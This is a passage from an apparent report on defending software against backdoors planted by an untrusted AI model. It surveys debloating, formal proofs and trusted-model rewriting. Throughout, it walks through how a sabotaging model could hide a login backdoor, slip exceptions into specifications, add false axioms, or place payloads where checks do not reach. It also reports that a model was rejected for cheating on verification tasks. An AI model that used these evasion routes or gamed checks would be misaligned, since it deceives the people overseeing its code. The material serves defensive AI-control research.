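Software engineers call the removal of unneeded code debloating. They usually do it to make programs smaller and leave less code for attackers to exploit. Debloating tools find code to cut in several ways. A coverage tool such as Cov runs the tests and deletes the lines that never ran. Chisel and Blade use delta debugging, which means they delete a piece of code, rerun the tests, and keep the deletion if everything still passes. Razor doesn't need the source code. It records which instructions of the compiled program the tests execute. Static tools such as Occam don't need tests. They work out which code can't be reached with the options the user plans to run the program with.

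Static tools are the safest, but they are poorly suited to this defence because they keep any code that some input can reach, including backdoors. They will keep the secret value in Case B, for example. The defence needs tools that remove whatever the tests don't use, and these do much more damage to the program.

In *Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured that damage on ten Unix utilities. They gave each debloating tool about a tenth of the available tests and used the rest to check the shortened programs. Their own tool, Leader, has a language model write more tests from the program's documentation before it removes any code. CovA is a version of Cov that uses static analysis to keep some code the tests missed.

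| Tool | Code removed | Unseen tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Debop | 76% | 54% |
| Cov | 74% | 57% |
| Chisel | 71% | 55% |
| CovA | 65% | 73% |
| Leader | 54% | 96% |
| Cov, given all the tests | 38% | 98% |

With all the tests, Cov found only 38% of the code unused, so the first three tools removed nearly twice as much as they should have. One of Chisel's tests used mkdir, the command that creates folders, to make one folder inside another. Chisel deleted the loop, so the shortened version couldn't handle a third level. Without Leader's extra tests, its programs passed 63% of unseen tests, down from 96%.

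Lin and colleagues also used a tool to scan the source code of 25 programs for weaknesses before and after the cuts. On average, Chisel removed 336 weaknesses per program and introduced 313. Cov removed 358 and introduced 445, while Leader removed 396 and introduced 76. The scanner only flags suspicious code, so many of these weaknesses may be harmless. But some of the new ones are real faults, such as a function that returns whatever is in memory because the line that set its result was cut.

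Tests can't fully measure what a tool breaks, because they may not exercise the rare functions it wrongly removed. Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues therefore cut down 11 programs by hand, keeping the error handling, and compared the results with the tools' output (*Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, 2026). On average, Chisel removed 73% of the needed lines, Blade 71%, Cov 55% and CovA 29%. The three static tools removed at most 6% of the needed functions on average, but kept 66% to 85% of the unneeded ones.

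Removing untested code badly damaged error handling. Cov deleted the part of mkdir that reports operating system failures, because no test had caused one. Bilal and colleagues argue that more tests of the usual kind won't solve this, because such tests vary the user's input while the disk and the rest of the machine keep working. Tests written by language models would probably make the problem worse. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, such tests rarely failed when an error-handling block was emptied, and delta debugging empties blocks when doing so makes no test fail.

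Removing code can be dangerous. While cutting code from rm, the command that deletes files, Blade removed a check that stops rm from following a folder's links to itself and its parent. The next test run deleted the system's folder of basic commands, and Blade crashed. Blade was running in a disposable container, a sensible precaution for any tool that runs partly deleted programs.

*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) tested ten tools on 20 programs, and only 13% of the attempts produced a sound result. A team that simply runs such a tool on its code may stop a backdoor, but it will probably break something as well.

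### Why the fallback matters more than the verdict

BlueChip also disabled mostly harmless pairs, including 38 of the 39 in two of its three designs. The processor still worked because each mistake caused only a brief switch to the emulator.

The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose a team removes code that legitimate users need once in 10,000 calls. If nothing replaces it, one call in 10,000 goes wrong. If a trusted replacement that is 100 times slower handles that call, every call gets the right answer and the average call takes about 1% longer. The team can then remove anything the tests don't need, and has no reason to keep code just because it looks harmless.

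Many debloated programs have no fallback for removed code and keep running when they reach it. After Chisel and Blade cut the error handling from uniq, a command that removes repeated lines, an invalid argument made the program loop forever. CovA cut the compression tool gzip down to decompression but left fragments of the compression code. When Bilal and colleagues asked this version to compress a file, it deleted the original and produced no output. Programs debloated by Razor, by contrast, stop when they reach removed code.

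Stopping is a reasonable fallback where an interruption does little harm, as with a refused login, but a poor one for software that controls a medical pump. It also lets a saboteur who knows which code was removed halt the service, though an outage is usually better than a theft. BlueChip has a similar weakness. Hicks and colleagues note that an attacker who took over the emulator could stop the computer from making progress, but couldn't re-enable the disabled circuit.

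Replacing the removed code with trusted code does more than stopping the program would, but whoever writes the replacement has to know what the removed code was supposed to do. For BlueChip, the instruction set defined this. A software team needs a similarly clear requirement, and the replacement mustn't call the code it replaces.

### Cases A and B

In Case A, flatmap-stream's hidden code could be decrypted only in Copay, so the step that starts the decrypted code would never have run in other projects. A coverage tool using event-stream's own tests would have deleted that step, but one using the Copay wallet's tests would have kept it, because the hidden code did start there, even though it quit immediately in a test build. Delta debugging would probably have deleted the step with either set of tests, since no test result depended on it.

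The fallback for removed code can be a stub that records any attempt to run it and then stops. Copay's developers would then have seen an error while building their release, before the malicious version reached any users. But they would have had to remove unused code again after every update, because the malicious code arrived in an update.

Suppose the login check in Case B accepts an access code if it matches the one on record or if its hash matches a stored constant. Both comparisons are on a line that every login executes, so a coverage tool keeps them. Delta debugging can remove the backdoor by deleting the second comparison, because all the tests pass without it.

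But it can also delete half of the first comparison, leaving the mutant that checks only half of the access code. If no test fails on that mutant, the deletion stays, and an attacker who makes a million guesses a second can get into Ada's account within 72 minutes.

A fallback like BlueChip's protects against both errors. The team runs the original check alongside the shortened one, and whenever their results differ, it uses the result of a slow, simple check written by a trusted author. The results differ on the secret value, which only the original accepts, and on a half-right code, which only the shortened version accepts. In both cases the trusted check looks up the record and refuses the login. The team can run the original here because its payload is only a wrong answer, whereas in Case A the hidden code must not run at all.

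The arrangement makes sense for a large function whose trusted replacement is too slow for everyday use. A login check is small enough that the trusted version can handle every login, so the team can discard the untrusted one.

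## Requiring a specification and a proof

Some functions are too difficult for a trusted model to write, so a team may still want the untrusted model's version. The team can require the untrusted model to supply, along with the code, a mathematical proof that the code gives the right answer for every possible input. A small program then checks the proof. No such proof exists for a login check with the backdoor in Case B, so the team rejects the code without learning the secret value.

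The team has to trust the proof checker and the specification (the precise statement of what the code must do), but not whoever wrote the code or the proof.

### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) develops this arrangement for computers that run programs from strangers. The host, the computer that will run the program, first publishes a safety policy, which sets out what a program may do and what must be true when it starts and finishes. The program's author writes the program and a proof that it complies. The host then uses the program's instructions to compute a logical formula, called the verification condition, whose truth guarantees compliance, and checks that the author's proof proves this formula. Because the host computes the formula from the code it received, an author can't pass off a proof about another program. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof,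 either the check fails or the program still complies.

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. Necula estimated that a simple checker would take only a couple of pages of code. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a later system in which the user had to trust less than 2,700 lines of code. A program with a proof also needs no safety checks while it runs. Necula tried this on packet filters, small programs that select which network data an application receives. The filters with proofs ran ten times faster than equivalent filters written in the interpreted language that operating systems commonly used to keep filters safe.

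These early policies covered safety, for example by stopping a program from reading memory that didn't belong to it. A policy that didn't authorise access to files could also have ruled out the payload in Case A. But the payload in Case B is only a wrong answer, so the team has to specify the right answer to rule it out.

### A specification for the login check

A precondition states what must be true when a function starts, and a postcondition states what must be true when it finishes. The specification below is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The word "requires" introduces the precondition, and each "ensures" introduces one clause of the postcondition.

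```
method Login(user: string, code: bv64, records: map<string, bv64>)
    returns (ok: bool)
  requires |user| <= 100
  ensures user in records && records[user] == code ==> ok
  ensures ok ==> user in records && records[user] == code
```

The precondition limits user names to 100 characters. The first clause of the postcondition means that anyone who enters the access code on record gets a yes, and the second means that nobody else does.

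Let M stand for "the user is on record with this access code". An honest login check returns M, and both clauses then reduce to "if M, then M". The backdoored version returns "M or code = K", where K is the secret value. The first clause still holds, but the second becomes

(M or code = K) ⇒ M

This clause is false whenever somebody enters K and K isn't their code on record, and a single exception is enough to make it unprovable. The verifier treats the code as an unknown and searches for any value that would make the clause false, instead of trying the codes one by one.

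Hashing the secret value K defeats a fuzzer, but it doesn't help the saboteur meet a proof requirement. The saboteur would have to prove that no wrong code produces the stored hash, which is false because K is a wrong code that produces it. The verifier may be unable to work out K from its hash, but if it can't determine whether the claim is true, the team rejects the program.

Without the second clause, the specification requires only that the check accept the right code. The verifier would then accept both the backdoored version and a check that lets everybody in, because both meet that requirement.

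A precondition can also leave room for a backdoor. Even the full specification doesn't restrict what the login check does when a user name has more than 100 characters. A saboteur could write a check that accepts every such name and still prove that it meets the specification. If the code that calls the check also has a proof, that proof must show that the caller never passes on a longer name. Without that proof, an attacker could log in by typing a name that is too long.

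### How much verified code models can write

The team also has to reject honest code that arrives without a proof, so this defence is practical only if models can usually supply one. Researchers have tested models mainly in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. Dafny and Verus leave much of the reasoning to an automatic solver. In Lean, the author supplies a complete proof, which a small program called the kernel checks.

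*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), the largest benchmark of 2025, gave nine models a specification and required both code and proof, usually with five attempts. *AxDafny* (2026) also required both. *VeriContest* (2026) supplied the code as well as the specification in its proof task. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did the same, using the same problems and a newer model. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents prove or refute given statements about programs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) required the code and proofs of whole software projects. The table gives the best single model or system in each case.

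| Source | System | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny | Code and proof, 2,334 specifications | 67.5% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Verus | Code and proof, 2,166 specifications | 30.9% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Lean | Code and proof, 2,361 specifications | 17.9% |
| *AxDafny* | Dafny | Code and proof, 100 competition problems of medium difficulty | 52% |
| *VeriContest* | Verus | Proof only, 1,006 competition problems | 13.82% |
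| Serbanuta and colleagues | Verus | Proof only, the 50 of these problems with the longest known proofs | 98% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | Lean | Proof only, 1,325 theorems from 1,007 problems | 100% |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Lean | Proof or refutation, 189 VERINA tasks | 100% |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Lean | Proof or refutation, 77 AlgoVeri tasks | 100% |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Lean | Proof or refutation, 600 NTP4VC tasks | 99.5% |
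| Ganguly and colleagues | Lean | Proof or refutation, 143 CLEVER tasks | 79.0% |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Lean | Proof, 2,000 new statements about translated Rust programs | 52.7% |
| Ye and colleagues | Lean | Code and all proofs, 43 software projects | 63% |

Together, the nine models in the 2025 benchmark solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. A team can use this kind of combined score because it needs only one valid proof, from any model.

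A better model explains only part of the jump from 13.82% to nearly 100% on the VeriContest problems. VeriContest allowed one attempt at each proof. Serbanuta and colleagues, reporting on their own company's tool, let Claude Opus 5.5 run Lean without limit and submit each proof up to 40 times. Even so, 71% of the proofs passed on the first submission, and the median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The Verus rerun allowed ten attempts. The Verus proofs for these problems had been public for months, so Opus may have seen them, but nobody had published Lean proofs.

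New and larger tasks are still difficult. The system that Ganguly and colleagues built solved nearly all of three of the four public benchmarks, but it proved only about half of the statements that they generated, with 30 minutes allowed for each. In the test by Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.5 met 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects, and there were ten that no model completed. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSoftBench*, found that models were less likely to complete a proof that depended on more of the surrounding project. Missing proofs matter because a backdoor could be in the part of the code that lacks one.

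### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only what the specification requires. If the specification doesn't require ten wrong codes to lock an account, a check that never locks one can still be proved correct. In extreme cases, the specification requires almost nothing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a published method for generating Dafny code and ran it on a set of small programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The researchers' own method required every function to refer to a separate specification. Even then, 11.5% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another.

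Specifications often omit side effects. The specification of the login check describes only its answer, so a version that also sends each access code to a stranger could satisfy it. flatmap-stream in Case A could have satisfied a similar specification, because its visible results were correct. The team can prevent this by also requiring a proof that the code makes no outside calls, or by accepting only code in a language that can't make them.

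Anyone allowed to add axioms, which are statements the checker accepts without proof, can prove anything by adding a false one. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen out solutions that told the verifier to assume a falsehood or skip a proof. To prevent this, Ganguly and colleagues fix the statement to be proved in advance and accept only axioms from a short list. Ye and colleagues also copy the model's permitted contributions into a clean version of the project before checking them. In their test, the checks had rejected GPT-5.5's work as cheating on 14% of the specifications it failed to meet. Nobody had asked the model to sabotage the work, so a team should expect at least as much cheating from a model that is trying to.

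The proof also doesn't cover unverified code around the function. The login check relies on the table of records being right, so if another part of the program adds an attacker to the table, the check lets the attacker in and still meets its specification.

A compiler can insert a backdoor, as Thompson's did, even after the source code has been proved correct. Necula avoided this by proving properties of the machine code itself, and Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) built a Java compiler that produces machine code together with a proof of type safety. Those proofs covered safety but not whether a program returned the right answer. Diverse double-compiling instead uses a second compiler to check the first. Proving properties of Rust code in Lean requires translating the code, and that translation could also go wrong. Serbanuta and colleagues compared 105 translated programs with the originals on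 19,555 test cases and found no differences. This is good evidence against accidental errors but weaker evidence against a hidden trigger.

The specification usually doesn't cover running time either. Of the 52 programs that *AxDafny* verified on problems of medium difficulty, only 6 passed the ordinary tests. Another 44 were too slow, and 2 used too much memory. Timing can also leak secrets. If the login check compares access codes byte by byte and stops at the first wrong byte, it meets the specification but takes slightly longer when more of the leading bytes are right. An attacker who could measure the difference exactly would need at most 2,048 guesses to work out Ada's code.

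### Bugs in three verified systems

Human experts have left similar gaps. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate work across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or produced incorrect results.

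The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network. Faria (2017), in a mailing-list post about the study, quoted its finding that none of the bugs were in the distributed protocols, which the proofs covered. The researchers had spent more than eight months looking for bugs there.

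This is encouraging for proofs, but a saboteur could also use it to decide where to put a backdoor. A team that accepts verified code from an untrusted model should have a person or a trusted model write the shim layer, and should choose the verification tools itself.

### Who writes the specification

The specification is also safest when a person or a trusted model writes it. But writing specifications is difficult for models. In *VeriContest*, the best model wrote working code for 97.51% of the problems but an adequate specification for only 57.16%. If only the untrusted model can write the specification, the team has to check it.

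The usual way to check a specification is to test it on pairs of inputs and outputs. It should accept every correct output and reject every wrong one. *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that a postcondition that is always true gets a perfect score for accepting correct outputs, so testing it on wrong ones is essential. To produce wrong outputs, *SpecRL* (2026) has a model propose plausible mistakes, such as answers that are off by one. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) runs deliberately faulty versions of the code, and describes the resulting score as a proxy for completeness. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) searches for an output other than the intended one that the specification would accept.

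That search would quickly expose the login specification with its second clause missing, because the weakened specification accepts both yes and no for any wrong access code. The tester doesn't need to guess K.

A careful saboteur would leave a much smaller gap. It could keep both clauses and replace M in each with "M or code = K". The specification would then allow exactly one answer for every input, and that answer would be wrong only for K. Random checks of the specification would be as unlikely to find K as random tests of the code. A person would notice the exception in a two-line specification, but might miss it in a long one. The projects in the benchmark by Ye and colleagues have 2,705 specifications for 743 functions.

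The team can instead state a simple property that any correct specification must have, and also require a proof that the specification has it. For the login check, one such property is that no user has two valid access codes. Under the saboteur's specification, both Ada's own code and K are valid for Ada, so the proof fails. Somebody still has to think of the property, but one sentence is easier to get right than a whole specification.

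Reviewers sometimes miss weak specifications. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. Ye and colleagues reviewed all of their specifications by hand, then let AI agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs revealed several errors the reviewers had missed. They don't reveal a specification that is merely too weak, because code can easily satisfy it.

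Models sometimes write better specifications than the existing ones. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) found weak postconditions in existing Dafny programs. For four of those programs, models wrote specifications without that weakness. But according to *Intent Formalization* (2026), model-written postconditions caught only one in eight real bugs in a large collection of Java projects. None of these studies tested a model that was trying to weaken the specification without being noticed.

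### Whether proof can be a main safeguard

Bursuc and colleagues hope that people will eventually write only specifications and leave the programs to AI. They argue that testing can reveal bugs but can't normally show that none remain, citing a security flaw that stayed in the widely used Bash shell for 25 years. They think formal verification is still rare because it takes so much human labour, and that AI will soon make it much cheaper. Proofs that cost about a dollar each support this prediction.

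Others doubt that the method will spread far. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports considerable disagreement about whether it is practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* argues that formal specifications are "rarely truly complete" and that the finished code often departs from the verified design. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though it also calls formal verification a great starting point. The objection that code departs from the design applies when programmers implement a verified design separately, but much less when the proof is about the code itself, as in the benchmarks above.

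Incomplete specifications are the harder problem. Nobody has a formal definition of a helpful error message or a fair ranking of search results. A proof can be useful without covering everything, as Necula's policies were though they covered only safety, but a saboteur will then put its backdoor in behaviour the specification doesn't cover. How much a proof protects therefore depends on how much of the code's important behaviour the team can specify. Serbanuta and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how well their results carry over to customers' code, for which somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

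Jones (2017), replying to Faria on the mailing list, raised a separate objection, that techniques should be compared by how reliable they make software for the same resources. By that measure, testing may well be better against accidental bugs in many projects. But a proof can rule out a backdoor like the one in Case B, which random tests would almost certainly miss. A team can reasonably demand proofs for login checks, permission checks and other small functions whose right answers it can state exactly. It can't state them exactly for most of an online shop, so it also needs defences that work without a specification.

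## Having a trusted model rewrite the code

A trusted model writes a replacement for the untrusted model's code, and the team runs only the replacement. This doesn't require a formal specification. A backdoor can still get into the replacement, and how likely that is depends mainly on how much of the original code the trusted model works from.

### Three ways to rewrite

In trusted editing, the trusted model reads the untrusted source code and changes it, for example by simplifying it, translating it into another language or removing lines it can't justify. In regeneration, the trusted model isn't given the source. The team runs the original on many inputs, records the outputs, and has the trusted model write new code that produces the same outputs. The trusted model can also write the code from the requirement alone, without using the original code or its outputs.

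| Method | What the trusted model works from | What it can carry over | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted editing | The untrusted source code | Any backdoor it doesn't recognise | Details that it changes by mistake |
| Regeneration | Recorded inputs and outputs | Wrong answers that appear in the record | Side effects, and rare behaviour missing from the record |
| Writing afresh | The requirement | Nothing | Whatever the requirement leaves out, and the stronger model's skill |

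The choice matters most when the task is hard. Suppose an online shop needs a function that plans delivery routes, and the trusted model can't write a good one. It may still be able to follow and tidy up the untrusted model's version, so editing keeps much of the benefit of using the stronger model. Writing the function afresh loses that benefit. Regeneration probably does too, because working out a planning method is harder from a list of finished routes than from a description of the problem. Regeneration is better suited to existing components whose exact behaviour nobody has written down.

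Researchers have tested trusted editing mainly in work on AI control protocols. An early test in 2023, using models since superseded, found that it improved on simple baselines with some loss of usefulness. Lexo tested regeneration more directly against malicious code.

### How Lexo regenerates a component

Lexo works on one function at a time, usually from a small open-source package.

1. A language model reads the function's source and writes inputs for it, including ordinary values, edge cases and values that should cause an error.
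2. Lexo runs the original function on these inputs in an isolated environment and records each output or error. It discards very long pairs, because a padding function that returns a thousand spaces would fill up the model's working text.
3. Lexo measures how much of the original code the inputs exercised. If the figure is below 100%, the model writes more inputs, for up to three rounds. Lexo then carries on whatever the coverage.
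4. A separate instance of the model, which never receives the source, reads the recorded pairs and describes in plain language an algorithm that would produce them.
5. From the pairs, the description and the package's name, the model writes new code.
6. Lexo runs the new code on every recorded input and compares the results with the record. If any differ, the model sees the failed examples and revises the code, up to three times. Lexo then runs the original developers' tests, if there are any, and reports an error unless the new code passes all of them.

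The recorded pairs contain only values and error messages. A pair can show that a function turned 3 and 4 into 7, but not that the function also read a file or contacted a server. The model that writes the new code therefore receives no information about a side-effect payload, even if the payload ran while Lexo was recording.

Lamprou and colleagues tried this on a reconstruction of flatmap-stream, the malicious package in the event-stream attack. Lexo recorded 13 input-output pairs, which exercised 74% of the code and didn't activate the attack. The new version reproduced all 13 pairs and passed all 5 of event-stream's tests. The researchers read it and found nothing malicious. The process took a little over ten minutes and cost $0.10. Lexo doesn't require 100% coverage because, in cases like this one, the code that wasn't exercised may be the attack.

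The researchers tested ten components, some from publicised incidents and some they had built, and report that no malicious behaviour remained in any of the new versions. One component was ctx, a Python package. An attacker had added a method to it that sent the machine's environment variables, which often contain passwords, to a remote server. In Lexo's version, the method did nothing. A tool that removes only unused code would have kept the malicious code if any test called the method, because the code had no rare trigger.

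### How often regeneration works

Most components that a team regenerates will be harmless, so Lexo also has to produce working replacements for those. Lamprou and colleagues ran Lexo on 147 harmless components with four models.

| Model used by Lexo | Correct replacements | Matched all recorded pairs but failed the developers' tests | Did not match the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 15 | 129 |
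| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 14 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 43 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86 | 18 | 43 |

With GPT-5 mini, Lexo regenerated 86 components and declined the other 61. Each component took about half an hour and cost less than $0.10 on average. The new versions were on average less than 0.1% slower than the originals, and 41 were faster.

Lexo relies on the developers' tests to reject wrong replacements that match the recorded pairs. Of the 104 GPT-5 mini versions that matched their pairs, 18 (17%, the middle column) were wrong, and Lexo would have accepted them without those tests. With GPT-4o, it would have accepted 43 wrong versions out of 102. Trusted models are usually the weaker ones, so a team should expect plausible but wrong replacements and have independent tests to catch them.

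Many of the mistakes were in edge cases. Lexo's versions of functions that check a value's type often missed peculiarities of JavaScript. Lexo also did poorly on complicated text processing, all but the simplest mathematics, and functions that take other functions as inputs. Harp, an earlier system designed specifically for text processing, regenerated 14 of the 17 components in its own benchmark, while Lexo regenerated 5. But Harp requires experts to design a small programming language for each kind of component.

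The researchers also removed parts of Lexo to see which ones mattered. The number of correct replacements fell from 86 to 62 without the plain-language algorithm, and to 27 without the recorded pairs. Withholding the package's name made no difference, which suggests that the model wasn't just using the name to recall a famous package's code. But some of these packages have tens of millions of downloads a week, so the recorded pairs alone may have been enough for it to reproduce the published code from memory.

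### Asking a model to clean the source instead

A simpler approach, and a basic form of trusted editing, is to show a model the malicious source and ask for a clean version. Lamprou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on the same malicious components. The model cleaned several simple ones, including the text-comparison package with a backdoor triggered by a secret string. It failed on a padding function that also downloaded code from a web address and ran it, because it treated the download as an ordinary operation. It couldn't clean components that contained compiled code, since it had no source to read, and it left the payloads in the two components that the researchers had reworked to look harmless. Lexo succeeded on all of these components.

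The comparison put editing at a disadvantage. The researchers used one fairly small model and one prompt, which asked it to find and remove anything malicious, so the result depended on the model's judgement of what is malicious. A team that knows a padding function only has to return text could instead tell the model to remove every line that accesses a file, a network or another program. The model then wouldn't have to decide whether the download was suspicious. Such instructions work only for components with a narrow job, which are also the ones that suit Lexo.

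### What Lexo takes for granted

Lexo relies on a trustworthy model to do the rewriting. If that model were a saboteur, it could plant its own backdoor in the new code, and Lexo's comparison with the recorded pairs wouldn't reveal a backdoor that rarely triggers.

Text in the untrusted code or its outputs could mislead even a trusted model. The model that writes the inputs reads the untrusted source, and the model that writes the new code reads the outputs. Lexo strips comments from the inputs because they might pass on a description of malicious behaviour, but it keeps ordinary text values. For compiled components, Lexo can write inputs using only the names of the function and its arguments. A cautious team could do this for every component, though doing so would probably record less of the legitimate behaviour.

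Lexo also rejects many components, so the team needs a rule for handling them. For example, it rejects a function that returns another function, or one that it detects using the clock, the file system or the network. A saboteur can easily write a component with one of these features. If the team then runs the original, the saboteur has avoided the defence without hiding anything. Lexo rejected 41% of the harmless components, so a rejection isn't good evidence of an attack. The safe rule is to do without the component or replace it in another way, which becomes a greater burden the more often Lexo rejects components. The same rule applies if a replacement fails the developers' tests, since a saboteur that wrote the tests could have made any clean version fail.

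Size is another limit. Lamprou and colleagues say that Lexo suits components of about 150 lines or less. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models whole compiled programs with their documentation and asked them to build new programs that behaved the same way. No model fully succeeded on any task, and the best passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks. Those results are from May 2026, and newer models may do considerably better.

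*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the benchmark's rules, which forbid agents from looking up the original source code, installing the original program, or wrapping it inside their own. A team that regenerates software for security needs the same rules, because a new program that calls the old one would pass every comparison and still contain the backdoor.

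### What happens to Case B

Lexo isn't designed to remove payloads that change a function's result, but it may do so anyway. In Case B, that depends on whether the recorded inputs include the secret access code.

Lexo recorded an average of 32 input-output pairs per component. If it chose the inputs at random, the formula for random tests would also give the chance that the record contains a wrong answer. That chance would be 97% if one input in ten triggers the wrong answer, about 3% if one in a thousand does, and practically zero if only one 64-bit value does. Lexo accepts only new code that matches every pair, so the new code would have to reproduce any wrong answer in the record.

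Ordinary tests can catch the frequent errors first. If a login check has passed a million random tests and the recorded inputs resemble the test inputs, there is probably less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that any of the 32 recorded answers is wrong.

But the model that writes Lexo's inputs reads the source to look for edge cases, so the inputs aren't random. If the secret value appears in the source as a plain number, the model may well choose it as an input. Lexo then records that the original login check accepts it, and the new check has to accept it too. If the source contains only a hash of the value, the model can't work out the value, so Lexo doesn't record it and the backdoor disappears. Regeneration is therefore more likely to copy a badly hidden backdoor of this kind than a well-hidden one.

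Trusted editing has the opposite weakness. An editor will probably delete a plain secret number from a login check, but it may keep a hash comparison because it looks like a normal part of the login code. A team could use both methods by having an editor clean the source before Lexo records any examples.

The team can also check the recorded pairs against the requirement that only the access code on record may let a user in. If a wrong access code gets a yes in one of the pairs, the team has found the backdoor. If the team then removes that pair, the new program no longer has to reproduce it.

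Regeneration also loses legitimate behaviour that is missing from the record. Suppose the original login check refuses suspended accounts, and none of the 32 examples involves one. The new version may let suspended users back in. Neither the secret code nor this rule appears in the record, so the trusted model can't drop one and keep the other. A team can add an example that covers the rule only if someone knows the rule exists.

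### How faithfully models rewrite code

Editing should preserve more of the original, and several studies have measured how much. For *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify short Python programs or make them faster, and to return a program unchanged if they couldn't safely improve it. The researchers then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and counted any difference in output as a failure. Between 19% and 35% of the rewrites failed, depending on the model.

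About 22% of those failures, or nearly 6% of all the rewrites, passed all the existing tests. More tests of the same kind didn't help. One of the three collections of programs had 21 tests per problem and another had 3, but the tests missed about the same share of failures in both. The best of these models was GPT-4o, so current models should make fewer mistakes. However, the programs were much simpler than most real software.

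Comparing the structure of the code is a weaker check. In *REFINE* (2026), between 81.8% and 90.0% of model rewrites passed a full set of static checks, such as whether the public functions and error handling are still there. The study warns that passing these checks doesn't prove that the program behaves the same way. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) cites earlier work on Java and Python that similarly concluded that calling a change a refactoring doesn't guarantee that behaviour stayed the same.

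For a defence against backdoors, the more useful measure is what happens to security flaws. In *When Code Crosses Borders*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had five models translate 720 security-related files into other programming languages, producing 6,000 translations. Some files contained a known vulnerability, and in others the developers had already fixed one. Security researchers judged the results with help from language models.

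| Translation | Sound files that became less secure | Vulnerable files that kept the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Java to Python | 42.6% | 69.3% |
| Java to Go | 38.5% | 65.7% |
| PHP to Python | 41.5% | 75.7% |
| PHP to Go | 37.6% | 72.7% |
| C or C++ to Rust | 18.2% | 54.5% |
| All | 36.9% | 65.4% |

Translation removed about a third of the existing vulnerabilities but introduced new ones into about a third of the files that had been secure. Typical new flaws were missing checks on user input and ordinary functions used in place of safe ones. When given relevant examples of past mistakes, the models introduced 32.8% fewer flaws.

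The vulnerabilities in this study were accidental, and nobody asked the models to remove them. An editor told to look for problems should do better, and so should newer models, since these were from 2024 and early 2025. But a deliberately hidden backdoor would be harder to remove than an average vulnerability, and the 65% figure is a reason not to assume that a model will remove a backdoor just by rewriting every line.

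Rust gave the best results partly because the language prevents many memory errors. A team that has to translate untrusted code anyway can choose a language with such protections. These protections don't help with Case B, because a login check that accepts a secret value doesn't break any of Rust's rules.

#### A large translation that copied its original

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger translation. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its 535,496 lines of code were written in the language Zig. Sumner, who created Bun, had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate all of it into Rust in 11 days for about $165,000. He works at Anthropic, which makes the model and owns Bun.

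One instance of the model translated each file, and at least two others, which saw only the change, looked for mistakes in it. Sumner merged the translation once it passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The translation still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but worked differently. In one case, an instruction sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the code worked in test builds but failed in release builds. The fault was accidental, but it escaped testing for the same reason as the attack in Case A.

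Nineteen regressions in half a million lines is impressive for honest software, but such a close translation would be a problem for untrusted code because it could preserve a backdoor. The Zig and Rust excerpts that Bun published side by side share their structure and even their comments. The translation also copied an off-by-one error from the original, which a separate mistake then made reachable in real projects. When the error occurred, Rust stopped the program instead of letting it write to the wrong part of memory. If the Zig code had contained a secret password and the Rust version had left it out, the model instances reviewing the translation might have reported the omission as a mistake, because their job was to find differences.

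#### A fresh version that lost hidden protections

Writing code afresh avoids copying the original but can lose protections that nobody wrote down. Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how one engineer at Cloudflare and an AI model rebuilt Next.js, a popular website framework, for about $1,100. Within days, the security company Hacktron ran its AI auditing tool on the result, called vinext, and got 45 findings. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) lists 24 that a person confirmed, four of them critical.

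One of the flaws could send a user's private profile to everyone who made the same request afterwards. Next.js prevents this by not sharing a stored response between users when the request contains login details, but the new version lacked that rule. According to Hacktron, the Next.js developers had added the rule after problems in real use, and no test or public document mentioned it. Another flaw could give one user's session to another when their requests overlapped. The tests didn't reveal it because they sent one request at a time.

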